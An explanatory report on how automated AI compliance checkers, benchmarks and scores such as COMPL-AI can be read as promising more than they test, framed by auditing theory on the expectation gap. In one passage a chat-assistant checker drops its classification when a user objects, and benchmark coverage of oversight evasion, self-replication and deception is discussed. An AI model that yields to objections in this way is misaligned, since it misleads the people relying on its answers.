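# The expectation gap in automated AI compliance assessments

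## What an assurance report promises and what readers expect of it

Companies that build or buy AI systems can use software called a compliance checker to assess those systems against a framework, meaning a law, standard or voluntary guide that lists what an AI system or its maker must do. The checker takes questionnaire answers, documents or a model's outputs and reports how well the system meets the framework's requirements. It typically tests only some of them. The expectation gap is the difference between what readers believe an assessment does and what it does, or can reasonably do. The term dates from the 1970s and comes from the auditing of company accounts, which is still the focus of most research on the gap.

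In a hypothetical case, the supplier of a program that ranks job applicants runs a compliance checker for the EU AI Act and shows a prospective buyer the result, "94% compliant". The buyer takes this to mean that the program is lawful apart from some minor gaps, and signs the contract. Suppose, though, that the Act imposes 100 requirements on the program, the checker tests 50 of them, and the program passes 47, which gives the 94%. If every test is correct, the program fails three requirements and may or may not meet the 50 that were not tested, so it could meet anywhere from 47% to 97% of the total. Even at 97% it would not be lawful, because it would have to meet all 100.

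Four frameworks come up repeatedly in such assessments. The EU AI Act is the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI. It sorts systems by risk and places its heaviest duties on providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, with further duties for deployers, who use it. The NIST AI RMF is a voluntary guide to managing AI risks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for an organisation's policies and processes for managing its AI work. An outside body can certify an organisation against it, but the certificate covers the management system, not any particular AI product. SOC 2 is older and is not specific to AI. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant reports on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, other matters such as privacy and availability.

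### The parts of an assurance engagement

Assurance is an independent party's conclusion, based on evidence, meant to raise a reader's confidence in a claim. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international rules for it, and its general standard for work other than financial audits is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). At least three parties take part. The responsible party answers for the thing under examination, the assessor (the IAASB's term is "practitioner") examines it, and the intended users make decisions using the report. The assessor cannot be either of the other two. The responsible party may be one of the users but not the only one. *The five elements*, a short guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), also includes this last condition.

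Besides the parties, an engagement needs a subject matter, criteria to measure it against, enough evidence of good enough quality, and a written report with a conclusion. The IAASB distinguishes the subject matter from the information produced by measuring it. In the invented case, the hiring program's compliance is the subject matter, and "94% compliant" is the information. In the most common kind of engagement, someone other than the assessor produces the information, and the assessor concludes whether it is materially wrong. The buyer has a claim on which an assessor could give assurance, but no assessor has done so yet. The supplier ran the software, and the software's vendor may never have looked at the hiring program.

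An assessor may also do the measuring itself, which the IAASB calls a direct engagement. In the IAASB's example, a statement of greenhouse gas emissions, the assessor would, where relevant, calibrate the monitoring devices or test their calibration, which someone who only compiles the figures would not do. For a compliance checker, the equivalent would be to check whether each automated test detects what it is supposed to detect.

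The IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to intended users. Criteria are complete if they omit no relevant factor that could reasonably be expected to affect users' decisions. A vendor can write criteria and sell them as a proprietary product, although their origin may affect how much work an assessor must do to judge whether they are suitable. Criteria that cover half a statute would probably be incomplete if presented as covering all of it, but they could be suitable for a report on that half alone.

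### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and agreed-upon procedures

Assessors give two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited, which differ in how much engagement risk the assessor accepts. Engagement risk is the risk of reaching an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the assessor reduces this risk to an acceptably low level, but almost never to zero, because assessors test selectively, exercise judgment and use evidence that is more often persuasive than conclusive. For limited assurance, the assessor accepts a higher risk and does less work, for example by examining fewer items or relying more on questions to staff.

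Both levels of assurance use the same threshold for a material error, because that threshold depends on what users need to know. The conclusion that readers see is worded differently at each level.

| Engagement | Who settles the tests | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | The assessor, who adds tests as the evidence requires | A positive opinion: the entity "has complied, in all material respects", with the law |
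| Limited assurance | The assessor, who does less but must follow up signs of material error | A negative statement: "nothing has come to our attention" that suggests material non-compliance |
| Agreed-upon procedures | The assessor and the client, with third parties where appropriate | Factual findings from each procedure, with no overall conclusion |

Limited assurance ranges from a level that raises users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential" to one just short of reasonable assurance. Two reports with the same negatively worded conclusion can therefore rest on very different amounts of work. The IAASB requires each report to include a summary of what the assessor did and a warning that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given.

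Agreed-upon procedures give no assurance in the IAASB's sense. For example, a client might ask an accountant to compare 40 invoices with 40 delivery notes and report how many match. The reader then decides whether the result is good enough. The current standard for this work, ISRS 4400, covers engagements agreed since 1 January 2022, according to the *IAASB Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance* listing from IRBA, South Africa's audit regulator.

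A compliance checker's run resembles agreed-upon procedures more than either level of assurance. Someone fixes the tests beforehand, and the software performs them and lists the findings. The headline, however, can differ from what a report on agreed-upon procedures would say. The IAASB tells assessors who report on non-assurance work to avoid misusing the words "assurance", "audit" and "review", and to avoid any statement that readers could reasonably mistake for a conclusion meant to raise their confidence. "47 of 50 tests passed; 50 requirements not tested" is a finding, but reporting that result as "94% compliant" makes it read like an opinion on the whole law.

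### A narrow scope and a scope limitation

A report's scope statement describes what the assessor examined, against which criteria and for which period. The client and assessor can agree on a narrow scope before the work begins. Under ISAE 3000, an assessor can report on one aspect of a larger subject when suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, but the report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the whole. The assessor must also consider why the client wants only that part examined. In the IAASB's example, a company seeks assurance on a few programmes with good environmental results, and the assessor should consider whether it is leaving more significant programmes with worse results out of the report.

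A scope limitation arises when the assessor cannot get evidence needed for the agreed conclusion. Financial auditors have the most developed rules for this, in the IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*. The cause may be an event outside the company's control (a fire destroys the accounting records), the timing of the auditor's work (the auditor is appointed too late to watch the stock count), or management (it refuses to let the auditor watch the count). Being unable to carry out a particular procedure is not a limitation if another procedure provides the evidence.

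When no other procedure can provide the missing evidence, the auditor considers how seriously undetected errors could affect the accounts. If the possible effects are material but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion that the accounts are sound "except for the possible effects" of the matter. If the effects could be both material and pervasive, the auditor gives a disclaimer of opinion, formally declining to express an opinion on the accounts. (An ordinary disclaimer is different: it is a line of text about what a result does not establish or who may not rely on it.) Effects are pervasive if, in the auditor's judgment, they spread beyond specific items, are confined to specific items that could make up a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures that are fundamental to understanding the accounts. When management causes the limitation, the auditor must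 first ask it to lift the restriction, then take the matter to the board and look for another way to get the evidence. If there is no other way and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor withdraws where that is practicable, and otherwise disclaims.

The wording rules are strict and are meant to keep readers from misunderstanding the report. A qualified opinion may not use "subject to", because the IAASB considers the phrase neither clear nor forceful enough. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not, in the same report, give a clean opinion on individual items under the same accounting rules. The auditor also may not add the usual section on key audit matters unless the law requires it, since detail about the work done could make the accounts look more credible than they should. These rules remain in use. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, issued its latest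 version of the standard as *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026).

The invented checker left 50 of 100 requirements untested, which would very likely count as pervasive in an audit of the whole. Yet this triggers neither a qualification nor a disclaimer of opinion, because those duties fall on an auditor who has undertaken to give an opinion on the whole and then lacks evidence for part of it. The checker's scope is whatever tests its developers wrote, and none of those are missing. A requirement with no test leaves no record of a failed attempt, so there is no visible gap in the evidence to report.

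The IAASB allows a narrow scope agreed in advance, but here the supplier and the vendor set the scope between them, perhaps without thinking about it, and no assessor asked whether the remaining half would satisfy the buyer or why the other half was absent. The result therefore lacks both the safeguards for an agreed narrow scope and those for a scope limitation. A case closer to a true scope limitation occurs when the checker contains a test but cannot run it, say because the supplier uploaded no documentation. If the software then drops that item from the calculation, the score can go up because evidence was missing. An auditor in the same position would have to modify the opinion if the possible effects were material.

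Auditors use AI tools too. In November 2026 the IAASB published the first of four guides on applying its quality management standards to AI-enabled tools, according to *International News*, a page from Singapore's institute of accountants, ISCA. The guides cover tools used in audits and other assurance engagements, where a firm is responsible for the conclusion. A supplier who runs a checker alone and forwards the score is outside such an engagement.

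### How auditors came to define the expectation gap

*Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), a study by the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), traces the term "expectation gap" to a 1974 paper by Carl Liggio, then general counsel of the accounting firm Arthur Young. Liggio defined the gap as the difference between the performance accountants expect of themselves and the performance users of financial statements expect of them. In 1978 the Cohen Commission, an American inquiry into auditors' responsibilities, adopted this definition. According to Kumari and Ajward's *Whether the audit expectation-performance gap is expanding amid changes in audit landscape?*, the accounting scholar Brenda Porter found it too narrow because it compares two sets of expectations and leaves out the possibility that auditors fall short of what they can and reasonably should do.

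Porter put society's expectations at one end and auditors' performance, as society perceives it, at the other. Everything between them belongs to the gap, in three parts:

- Unreasonable expectations are duties that people want auditors to perform but that auditors could not reasonably take on.
- Deficient standards are duties that people could reasonably expect but that no law or professional rule yet imposes.
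- Deficient performance covers duties that already exist and that auditors, in the public's view, perform badly.

Porter's doctoral thesis, *The audit expectation-performance gap and the role of external auditors in society* (1990), proposed two conditions for a reasonable expectation: the duty must fit the auditor's role in society, and its benefits must justify its cost. It also proposed remedies for each part of the gap: education and better communication for unreasonable expectations, wider auditing standards for deficient standards, and stricter enforcement for deficient performance.

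Porter then measured the parts of the gap with a survey in New Zealand, published in 1993, that asked auditors, company officers, the financial community and the public about 30 possible duties. According to *The audit expectation gap*, a research review by Quick (2020), 50% of the gap came from deficient standards, 34% from unreasonable expectations and 16% from deficient performance. Kumari and Ajward repeated the exercise in Sri Lanka three decades later with an updated list of 49 duties and 1,025 usable questionnaires. They attributed 56% to deficient standards, 19% to unreasonable expectations and 25% to deficient performance. The unreasonable expectations included that auditors guarantee that the accounts are correct and that the company is solvent. The duties missing from the standards included reviewing and reporting on the company's internal controls.

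These percentages are less exact than they look. For each duty, Kumari and Ajward took the percentage of non-auditors whose expectations went unmet, and added up the percentages within each part. Fifteen duties under deficient standards summed to 898 points, ten under deficient performance to 413, and eight under unreasonable expectations to 306. The 56% is 898 divided by the total of 1,617. A part therefore grows when the researchers list more duties under it. If the questionnaire had listed eight duties under deficient standards instead of fifteen, with the same average response, that part would have shrunk to about 40%. The cost-benefit test was also a proxy, which counted a duty as reasonable if both company officers and the financially informed users of audits favoured it on average. Despite these doubts, it still holds that deficient standards came out as the largest part in both countries.

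ACCA later divided the expectation gap differently, into three parts, and surveyed 11,000 members of the public in 11 countries. The knowledge gap consists of the public's mistaken beliefs about the work auditors carry out. The performance gap is the difference between what auditors actually do and what they are supposed to do. The evolution gap is the difference between what auditors are supposed to do and what the public wants them to do. Only 34% of respondents correctly identified the auditor's role, ranging from 25% in the United Kingdom to 48% in Greece. About 55% agreed that companies would not fail if auditors did their job as they should, and 70% wanted audit to evolve to prevent such failures.

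The two schemes overlap most on performance. ACCA's evolution gap does not separate reasonable wishes from unreasonable ones, a distinction Porter regarded as central. But ACCA does treat factual error about what the assessor did as a separate category, which Porter's division leaves implicit. The buyer in the invented case makes this error. It is reasonable to want to know whether a hiring program is lawful, but the buyer wrongly believes that the assessor determined this.

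### Porter's three parts in an automated AI assessment

All of these figures concern audits of company accounts, not how people read AI assessments. Porter's categories are easier to apply to AI assessments than her percentages are. Three hypothetical readings of the hiring program's score illustrate how the categories apply.

It is unreasonable for a buyer to expect the score to guarantee that the program will stay lawful after its next update. Human assessors do not promise this either. Under the IAASB's rules, a conclusion about a process ordinarily does not extend past the end of the period examined.

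The buyer may instead expect the result to list every requirement the checker did not test. This expectation probably passes Porter's test of reasonableness, because the vendor knows what its tests cover and could provide the list at little cost. If no rule obliges the vendor to provide it, the omission falls under deficient standards.

Deficient performance means the checker fails at something it claims to do. For example, a checker that tests for human oversight might mark the requirement "met" because the supplier uploaded a file with "oversight policy" in its title. If no one at the company can overrule the program, the requirement is not met and the result is a false pass.

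One score can have all three faults, and each needs a different fix. Teaching buyers about the limits of testing would not correct the false pass, and a more accurate test of human oversight would not reveal that 50 requirements have no test.

### The dispute over blame

Quick notes that the auditing profession has tended to attribute the expectation gap to users' and the public's misperception of audits, and he distinguishes a defensive response to the gap from a constructive one. Some evidence supports the profession's view. In ACCA's survey, 46% of those who correctly identified the auditor's role were content with auditors' present responsibility for fraud, against 18% of those who thought an auditor verifies the accuracy of the accounts. This correlation between understanding audits and expecting less of them does not show that teaching the others would lower their expectations. Quick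 doubts that anyone could educate millions of stakeholders in any case.

Critics reply that weak standards and poor work by auditors account for most of the problem. The two together make up 66% of the gap in Porter's figures and 81% in Kumari and Ajward's, subject to the doubts above about how the shares come about. ACCA, itself a professional body, concedes that some in the profession may have used public ignorance as a reason to resist change, but says that a knowledge gap "does not invalidate calls for auditors to do more".

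The defence from misperception looks even weaker for automated AI assessments. The auditor's sentence follows a published standard that is broadly the same across firms, so a reader could in principle learn once what it means. A vendor of compliance software that follows no such standard chooses its own tests, counting method and headline. If buyers take "94% compliant" to mean that a system is almost entirely lawful, they are misreading a phrase that the vendor could have worded differently.

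## What automated tools test and what they leave out

How much of a framework a compliance checker can test depends on what its users put into it. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, sorted checkers for the EU AI Act into four kinds by how they work. They searched Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and OpenAI's store of custom chatbots, as a software developer looking for help might, and collected 45 tools, which they inspected in September 2025. They kept 12 that were open to anyone, had a fair number of users, followed the final text of the Act and gave an assessment instead of general information. Companies made six of the 12, non-profits two, academics two, an independent builder one and the European Commission one. The most visited, a questionnaire run by a non-profit, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

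| Kind of tool | Number | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching questionnaire | 6 | Answers about the system's purpose, field of use and location | Each answer determines the next question, roughly as the Act's own conditions do | A risk category and a list of duties |
| Fixed questionnaire | 2 | Answers to one list of questions, mostly yes or no | Every user answers the same questions in the same order | A longer written report, in one case with a score |
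| Chat assistant | 2 | A description in the user's own words | A language model replies freely, or the user goes through a largely scripted interview | Conversational text |
| Technical analysis | 2 | A model's outputs, or documents about it | Software scores the outputs on benchmarks, or compares the documents with a checklist drawn from the Act | Benchmark scores, or a list of missing items |

Suppose the supplier of the hiring program from the earlier example tries each kind of tool. In a branching questionnaire, the supplier picks "employment" as the field of use, confirms that the program ranks candidates, and learns that it is high-risk. A fixed questionnaire covers the same points, along with many unrelated to hiring. With a chat assistant, the supplier describes the program and can ask follow-up questions. One of the two technical tools, COMPL-AI, runs benchmarks on the language model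 underneath the program. The other, AI Compliance Verifier, turns the text of the Act into a graph of linked concepts, derives a checklist from it, and looks for each item in the supplier's documentation. Only the two technical tools require evidence beyond the supplier's own description, although one of the chat assistants also accepts documents.

### How much of the EU AI Act the checkers cover

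Tao and colleagues then checked which of 18 articles of the Act each tool dealt with.

| Articles | Subject | Tools covering them (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 | Prohibited practices; which systems are high-risk | 10 each |
| 50, 51 | Telling people they are dealing with AI; which general-purpose models carry systemic risk | 9 each |
| 53, 55 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 7 and 6 |
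| 4, 16 | Staff knowledge of AI; duties of providers of high-risk systems | 6 each |
| 26 | Duties of deployers of high-risk systems | 5 |
| 9 to 15 | Risk management, data, documentation, logs, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy and security | 4 or 5 each |
| 27, 49 | Assessing the effect on fundamental rights; registering the system | 3 each |

Articles 9 to 15 contain most of the practical requirements for high-risk systems, and none of the six branching questionnaires covers any of them. The two chat assistants, the two technical tools and one fixed questionnaire cover these articles, except that COMPL-AI leaves out Article 12, on logs, and the fixed questionnaire leaves out Article 15, on accuracy and security. The technical tools skip Articles 5 and 6, so a supplier cannot use either one to find out whether the duties it examines apply.

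Even these counts overstate what the tools test, because Tao and colleagues looked for each article in a tool's inputs and outputs. A chat assistant therefore gets credit if it can discuss an article when a user brings it up. One of the two chat assistants, a custom version of ChatGPT named EU AI Act Insight, covers at least 17 of the 18 articles by this measure but doesn't test any systems against them. If only testing counts as coverage, at most two tools cover each of Articles 9 to 15, plus one questionnaire that accepts the user's answers without checking them.

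The selection of the 18 articles also favours the tools, and a tool could cover all of them and still leave out much of what a provider has to do. The selection began with a list of provisions that engineers can translate into technical properties, and the final choice depended on whether an article could show up in a checker at all. It omits Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, and Article 43, which covers the formal procedure for assessing conformity.

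Several of the tools were designed only for narrow tasks, such as classifying a system's risk, and Tao and colleagues accept that this partly explains their low coverage. The study also covered only free tools open to the public. Some of the same vendors sell compliance platforms to large companies, and software with access to a company's own records might do better on Articles 9 to 15, but the study provides no evidence on this.

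### Why classification is easier to automate than the duties that follow

A tool needs a few facts to put the hiring program in a risk category, all of which the supplier already knows: what the program is for, who uses it and where, and whether it does anything on a short list of sensitive activities. The Act names recruitment among its high-risk uses, so the program's purpose nearly settles its category. The European Commission has published guidance on prohibited practices and on what counts as an AI system, along with draft guidelines on high-risk classification that include practical examples. A tool builder can turn such material into questions fairly directly.

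Human oversight, the subject of Article 14, is much harder to test. A questionnaire can include "Can a person overrule the program?", and the supplier will answer yes. Checking that answer would mean finding out whether recruiters have a working override, know when to use it and have time to read the applications that the program ranked low, and whether anyone has ever changed a ranking. The evidence is in the user interface, training records, staffing levels and logs, and much of it belongs to the employer that bought the program, not to the supplier filling in the form. Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life, which answers given at one point in time cannot establish. Article 4, on AI literacy, concerns what an organisation's staff know, so there is no single system for a tool to examine.

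Classification also involves legal judgment, which a simple question can hide. In the TÜV Risk Navigator, a branching questionnaire, a user who selected "real-time biometric identification" was told that the system was "prohibited". The Act's ban concerns law enforcement in public places, so a company with a private use had to falsely select "none of the practices mentioned" to continue. Another tool avoided this problem by including the law-enforcement condition in the question. Ten of the 12 checkers automate classification. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes software that tests many of the harder provisions but leaves classification out on the grounds that it is a legal judgment, and assumes that someone has already settled it.

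None of the 12 tools explicitly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before drawing a legal conclusion from them. A supplier who misunderstands a term, or who describes the hiring program as an "administrative aid" and leaves out the ranking, gets the wrong category without any warning. Tao and colleagues point out that users could mislead the tools on purpose, by choosing vague descriptions or trying again until they get a better result.

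Chat assistants make it easier still. In one conversation that Tao and colleagues recorded, the assistant classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The second answer was right, but the assistant gave it because of the objection, and it might have abandoned a correct answer just as readily. EU AI Act Insight also gave different answers to the same prompt depending on which OpenAI model ran it. GPT-4o wrongly classified the system as prohibited, while GPT-5 correctly classified it as high-risk. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but an auditor would still find it hard to reproduce the result after the vendor had switched models.

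### What benchmark questions measure

Technical tools that score a model's outputs do not depend on the supplier's honesty in the same way, but they do need good tests. Many of those tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well widely used public benchmarks fit the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which spells out how providers of the most powerful models can meet their duties under the Act. The paper took from the Code a list of 13 capabilities (things a model can do, such as helping with a cyberattack) and nine propensities (things it tends to do, such as inventing facts).

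The study used six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. Five appear in the public documents of large AI developers, and the sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, is a newer set written by experts. More than half of the questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and another 30% come from BBQ, a test of social bias. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled every question with the capabilities and propensities that it tests. To check the labels, human experts labelled 597 questions themselves. Gemini's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, better than the two other models the team tried.

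On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark test for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% test for unreliable performance. One question can have several labels, and the average gives each benchmark equal weight so that MMLU does not dominate. No questions test three capabilities central to worries about losing control of AI: evading human oversight, copying or improving oneself, and doing AI research without human help. Five questions test acting autonomously, 17 test knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 31 test offensive hacking. BBQ supplies 96.4% of the questions on bias (54,202 of 56,249). A good result on bias in this collection would therefore almost entirely reflect performance on BBQ, which covers nine protected characteristics from a mostly Western point of view.

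Some of the large counts depend on broad labelling. MMLU provides 88,648 of the hallucination questions because the labelling treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, although not knowing a fact is different from inventing one. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment with human values test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. When Prandi and colleagues grouped their labels under the Code's four systemic risks, 88.2% of all questions fell under harmful manipulation and 0.4% under loss of control. The 88.2% figure counts every question about hallucination or bias as evidence about manipulation. Only 642 questions, about 0.3%, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

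The zeros also need careful interpretation. Prandi and colleagues studied public benchmarks, not developers' private tests, and they acknowledge that companies also commission confidential evaluations from specialists such as METR and Apollo. The counts also depend on which benchmarks they chose. SecureBio, a biosecurity test, appears in their table of tests that OpenAI and Anthropic cite but is not among the six they studied, which makes the 17 questions on weapons less surprising. The check of 597 questions can have included very few from the rarest categories, so the good agreement scores are weak evidence of how well Gemini would recognise those. Still, none of the six benchmarks was designed to test capabilities like self-replication, so a better labeller is unlikely to find many such questions in them.

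In a follow-up a year later, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) narrowed this finding. They selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and found material for all four of the Code's systemic risks, including loss of control. Public tests for that risk therefore exist, and the 2025 gap came partly from which tests developers cited and which ones Prandi and colleagues picked. Emmerson and colleagues report that coverage is still uneven, and they do not present their index as a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance. Having some benchmarks for each risk is also weak evidence that they test the specific capabilities that previously had no questions.

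### What the designers leave to people

Some tool designers disclose what they could not automate. AI Verify is a testing framework and software from Singapore, maintained by the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The framework has 11 principles, including transparency and human oversight, but in 2023 the software had technical tests for only three: fairness, explainability and robustness. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) adds that AI Verify could not test generative AI and set no standard for passing or failing. The foundation's later material also lists benchmarks and automated red-teaming, meaning attempts to provoke harmful outputs, for applications built on language models (AI Verify Foundation, 2024).

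Everything else is assessed through process checks, which a person has to answer. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, updated in May 2025 to cover generative AI, now has 106, with 17 under safety and only one under explainability. For each check, the company answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and points to evidence, usually a document. Software is used here too, but it only records and summarizes the answers, without checking whether they are true.

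AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) illustrates the result for a mock model that predicts whether borrowers will default. Of 85 process checks, the imaginary company answered "yes" to 32, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. The summary lists "3 / 3" technical tests as successfully run near the top, which means that all three ran to the end. In the robustness test, the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26% when the software slightly altered the data. Random guessing between two outcomes would be right about half the time. The framework has no pass mark, so this result did not count as a failure.

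Paul and Nandy go further towards full automation. Their Governance-as-Code turns parts of the EU AI Act into 43 criteria that a machine can check, in six modules covering data, outputs, human oversight, robustness, risk and logs. The checks run inside a company's deployment pipeline, the automatic sequence of steps that puts a new version of a program into use, and some continue while the system operates. Each check produces a pass or fail and records the article it relates to. Besides classification, Paul and Nandy exclude quality management (Article 17), the conformity assessment procedure (Article 43) and registration (Article 49), because these are things an organisation does rather than properties of a pipeline.

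For the provisions they do include, they had to replace the Act's wording with numbers. Article 15 requires "appropriate levels" of robustness without saying what those are. Governance-as-Code sets the required pass rate on a set of simulated attacks as follows:

threshold = the larger of (floor) and (baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the robustness the provider claims in its technical documentation. The tolerance is the largest drop from that level that the provider has declared acceptable, and the floor is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, an official standard. If a provider claims 95%, tolerates a drop of 3 points and uses a floor of 90%, the system must withstand 92% of the attacks. If it claimed only 88%, the system would have to withstand 90%, because 88% minus 3 points is below the floor. Providers that claim less therefore have a lower threshold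 to meet, down to a floor that for now rests on expert judgment. Paul and Nandy acknowledge this, and they record all three numbers with their sources so that an assessor can dispute them.

To test for bias, the assessment software sends the AI system the same request many times, changing only a detail about the customer, such as age or income. It then compares eight measurable features of the replies, including how often they hedge and how many direct recommendations they contain. The designers admit that this will miss any bias the eight features do not pick up. The criteria for human oversight can establish that the system pauses before an irreversible action, that enough replies go to human reviewers and that the reviewers can keep up with the queue, but not that a reviewer would notice a bad reply.

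Paul and Nandy tried the system on two products, a high-risk advisory chatbot and a generator of marketing text, and compared the results with experts' manual audits. The system found the same eight problems as the experts in the chatbot and the same four in the text generator. Auditing the chatbot took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing what the software had flagged. However, two products are a small sample, and the comparison cannot reveal problems that both the software and the experts missed. The designers name "misplaced confidence" as the main risk of their tool, since a passing pipeline "certifies only the criteria encoded".

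### Four ways of being partial

A checker can skip a requirement altogether, as the branching questionnaires do with Articles 9 to 15. A buyer could reasonably expect a list of such gaps. NIST set a precedent for this in its AI RMF by asking organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure.

A list of untested requirements would leave out those that are tested only by weak proxies. For example, one of AI Verify's process checks is alignment with existing data protection laws. According to the full text of the *AI Verify Testing Framework*, the evidence required is an internal policy requiring such alignment, but a company can have that policy and still break the law. Benchmarks can also be weak proxies because they usually word each question in only one way. Emmerson and colleagues reworded their questions and also placed them in simulated work situations. When they counted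 only a model's worst response to each item instead of averaging its responses, the scores of 18 models fell by 14 to 37 points. Some fall was inevitable, since the worst of several scores is never above their average, but the size of the fall suggests that a model's score on a single wording is an unreliable guide to how it will behave when people phrase things differently.

An assessment can also test the wrong object, typically a language model instead of the product built on it. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot in 2025 to see what testing the product involves, pairing 17 organisations that had generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the testers used standard benchmarks in only five of the 17 cases, mostly for general risks such as toxic content. These benchmarks did not help them check whether an application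 gave correct answers from a company's own documents. Testers relied more on data made for each application and on simulated unusual cases, and they needed human experts at every stage.

One application in the pilot screened job candidates, much like the hiring program in the example. Its tester calculated impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. A benchmark of the underlying language model could not provide those figures, because they depend on the model's instructions, the applications it processes and how far down the ranked list the employer reads. A product can also be safer than the model alone, for instance when a filter blocks harmful text the model would have produced.

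Finally, even a test of the right product may be out of date. The advisory chatbot that Paul and Nandy examined drew its answers from a collection of 84,000 documents, which its owner rebuilt every week. After three rebuilds in six weeks, the share of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%. The language model had not changed, and in Paul and Nandy's reading of Article 43, such a rebuild does not clearly count as the "substantial modification" that would require a new conformity assessment. Even if the earlier test result had been dated, a buyer who didn't know about the rebuilds could not have told that it was out of date.

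The hiring program passed 47 requirements, failed three and was not tested on the other 50. If every test was correct, it meets between 47% and 97% of the requirements. If ten of the passes show only that a document exists, the bottom of that range drops to 37%. If the supplier tested only the underlying model, or a version it has since replaced, none of the 47 passes or three failures is certain to hold for the program on sale, so it could meet anywhere from none to all of the 100 requirements.

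## How a partial result becomes a score or a certificate

The buyer of the hiring program sees "94% compliant" but not the list of tests behind it. COMPL-AI, one of the two technical tools described above, is a good example of how such a figure is produced, because its makers published each step. They work at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, and the Swiss start-up LatticeFlow AI.

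### From the text of the Act to a number

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, started from all the duties the EU AI Act sets for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and left users to work out which apply to them. They grouped these duties under six ethical principles in the Act's introductory text, derived 18 technical requirements from them, and attached benchmarks to 12 of the 18.

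COMPL-AI tests a language model on its own, outside any product, so it leaves out part of the law. It derives no technical requirement from the principle of human oversight, because that principle concerns how people deploy and control a whole system. Of the 18 requirements it does derive, six have no benchmark. Two of these, explainability and corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results), lack an accepted measure. Providers fill in forms for another two, the model's environmental impact and its general description. The last two are summaries that reuse results from other tests.

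For the remaining 12, the benchmarks test something narrower than what the Act asks for. On copyright, the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with the law, while the benchmark checks whether a model can recite passages from a set of copyrighted books. On interpretability, the Act calls for deployers to be able to make sense of a system's output, while the benchmarks measure calibration, meaning whether a model is right about as often as its stated confidence implies.

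Every benchmark gives a score from 0 to 1. COMPL-AI averages these into a score for each requirement and then averages the requirements, with equal weights throughout, leaving out any benchmark that could not run. These are the results for Claude 3 Opus, one of the strongest models of early 2024:

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Copyright; privacy; disclosing that it is an AI | 1.00 each |
| Harmful content | 0.99 |
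| Capabilities and limitations | 0.91 |
| Absence of bias | 0.86 |
| Robustness | 0.81 |
| Resistance to cyberattack | 0.80 |
| Fairness | 0.51 |
| Traceability of generated text | 0.00 |
| Training data; interpretability | Not run |
| Six other requirements | No benchmark |

The ten scores average 0.79. If the other eight requirements were scored from 0 to 1, the average over all 18 could be anything from 0.44 to 0.88.

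### What the average conceals

Guldimann and colleagues weight the requirements equally because the Act does not rank them. The lack of a ranking justifies equal weights, but not letting a high score on one requirement make up for a low score on another, which an average always does. The clearest case is the zero for traceability. The Act requires providers to mark generated text so that software can detect it, and none of the 12 models in the study did so, which the researchers treat as non-compliance. In the average, the perfect score for privacy offsets that zero, yet all 12 models got the perfect score because the benchmark could not detect memorised personal data in any of them.

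Missing tests also distort comparisons between models. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90 for robustness and Claude 3 Opus 0.81, but GPT-4 Turbo's score covers five tests and Claude's only two. On the two tests they share, their averages differ by 0.01.

How requirements are grouped also affects the score. When COMPL-AI averages within each principle first, Claude 3 Opus gets 0.82 overall instead of 0.79, partly because harmful content is the only scored requirement under its principle, so it counts for a fifth of the total instead of a tenth.

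A footnote in the paper calls COMPL-AI "not an official auditing software for EU AI Act compliance", and the paper says its scores cannot be turned into conclusions about compliance until concrete standards exist. It does conclude that none of the 12 models fully complies, mainly because developers disclose too little about training. The models' overall scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.81, and a reader could mistake the top score for "81% compliant" even though the paper considers that model non-compliant.

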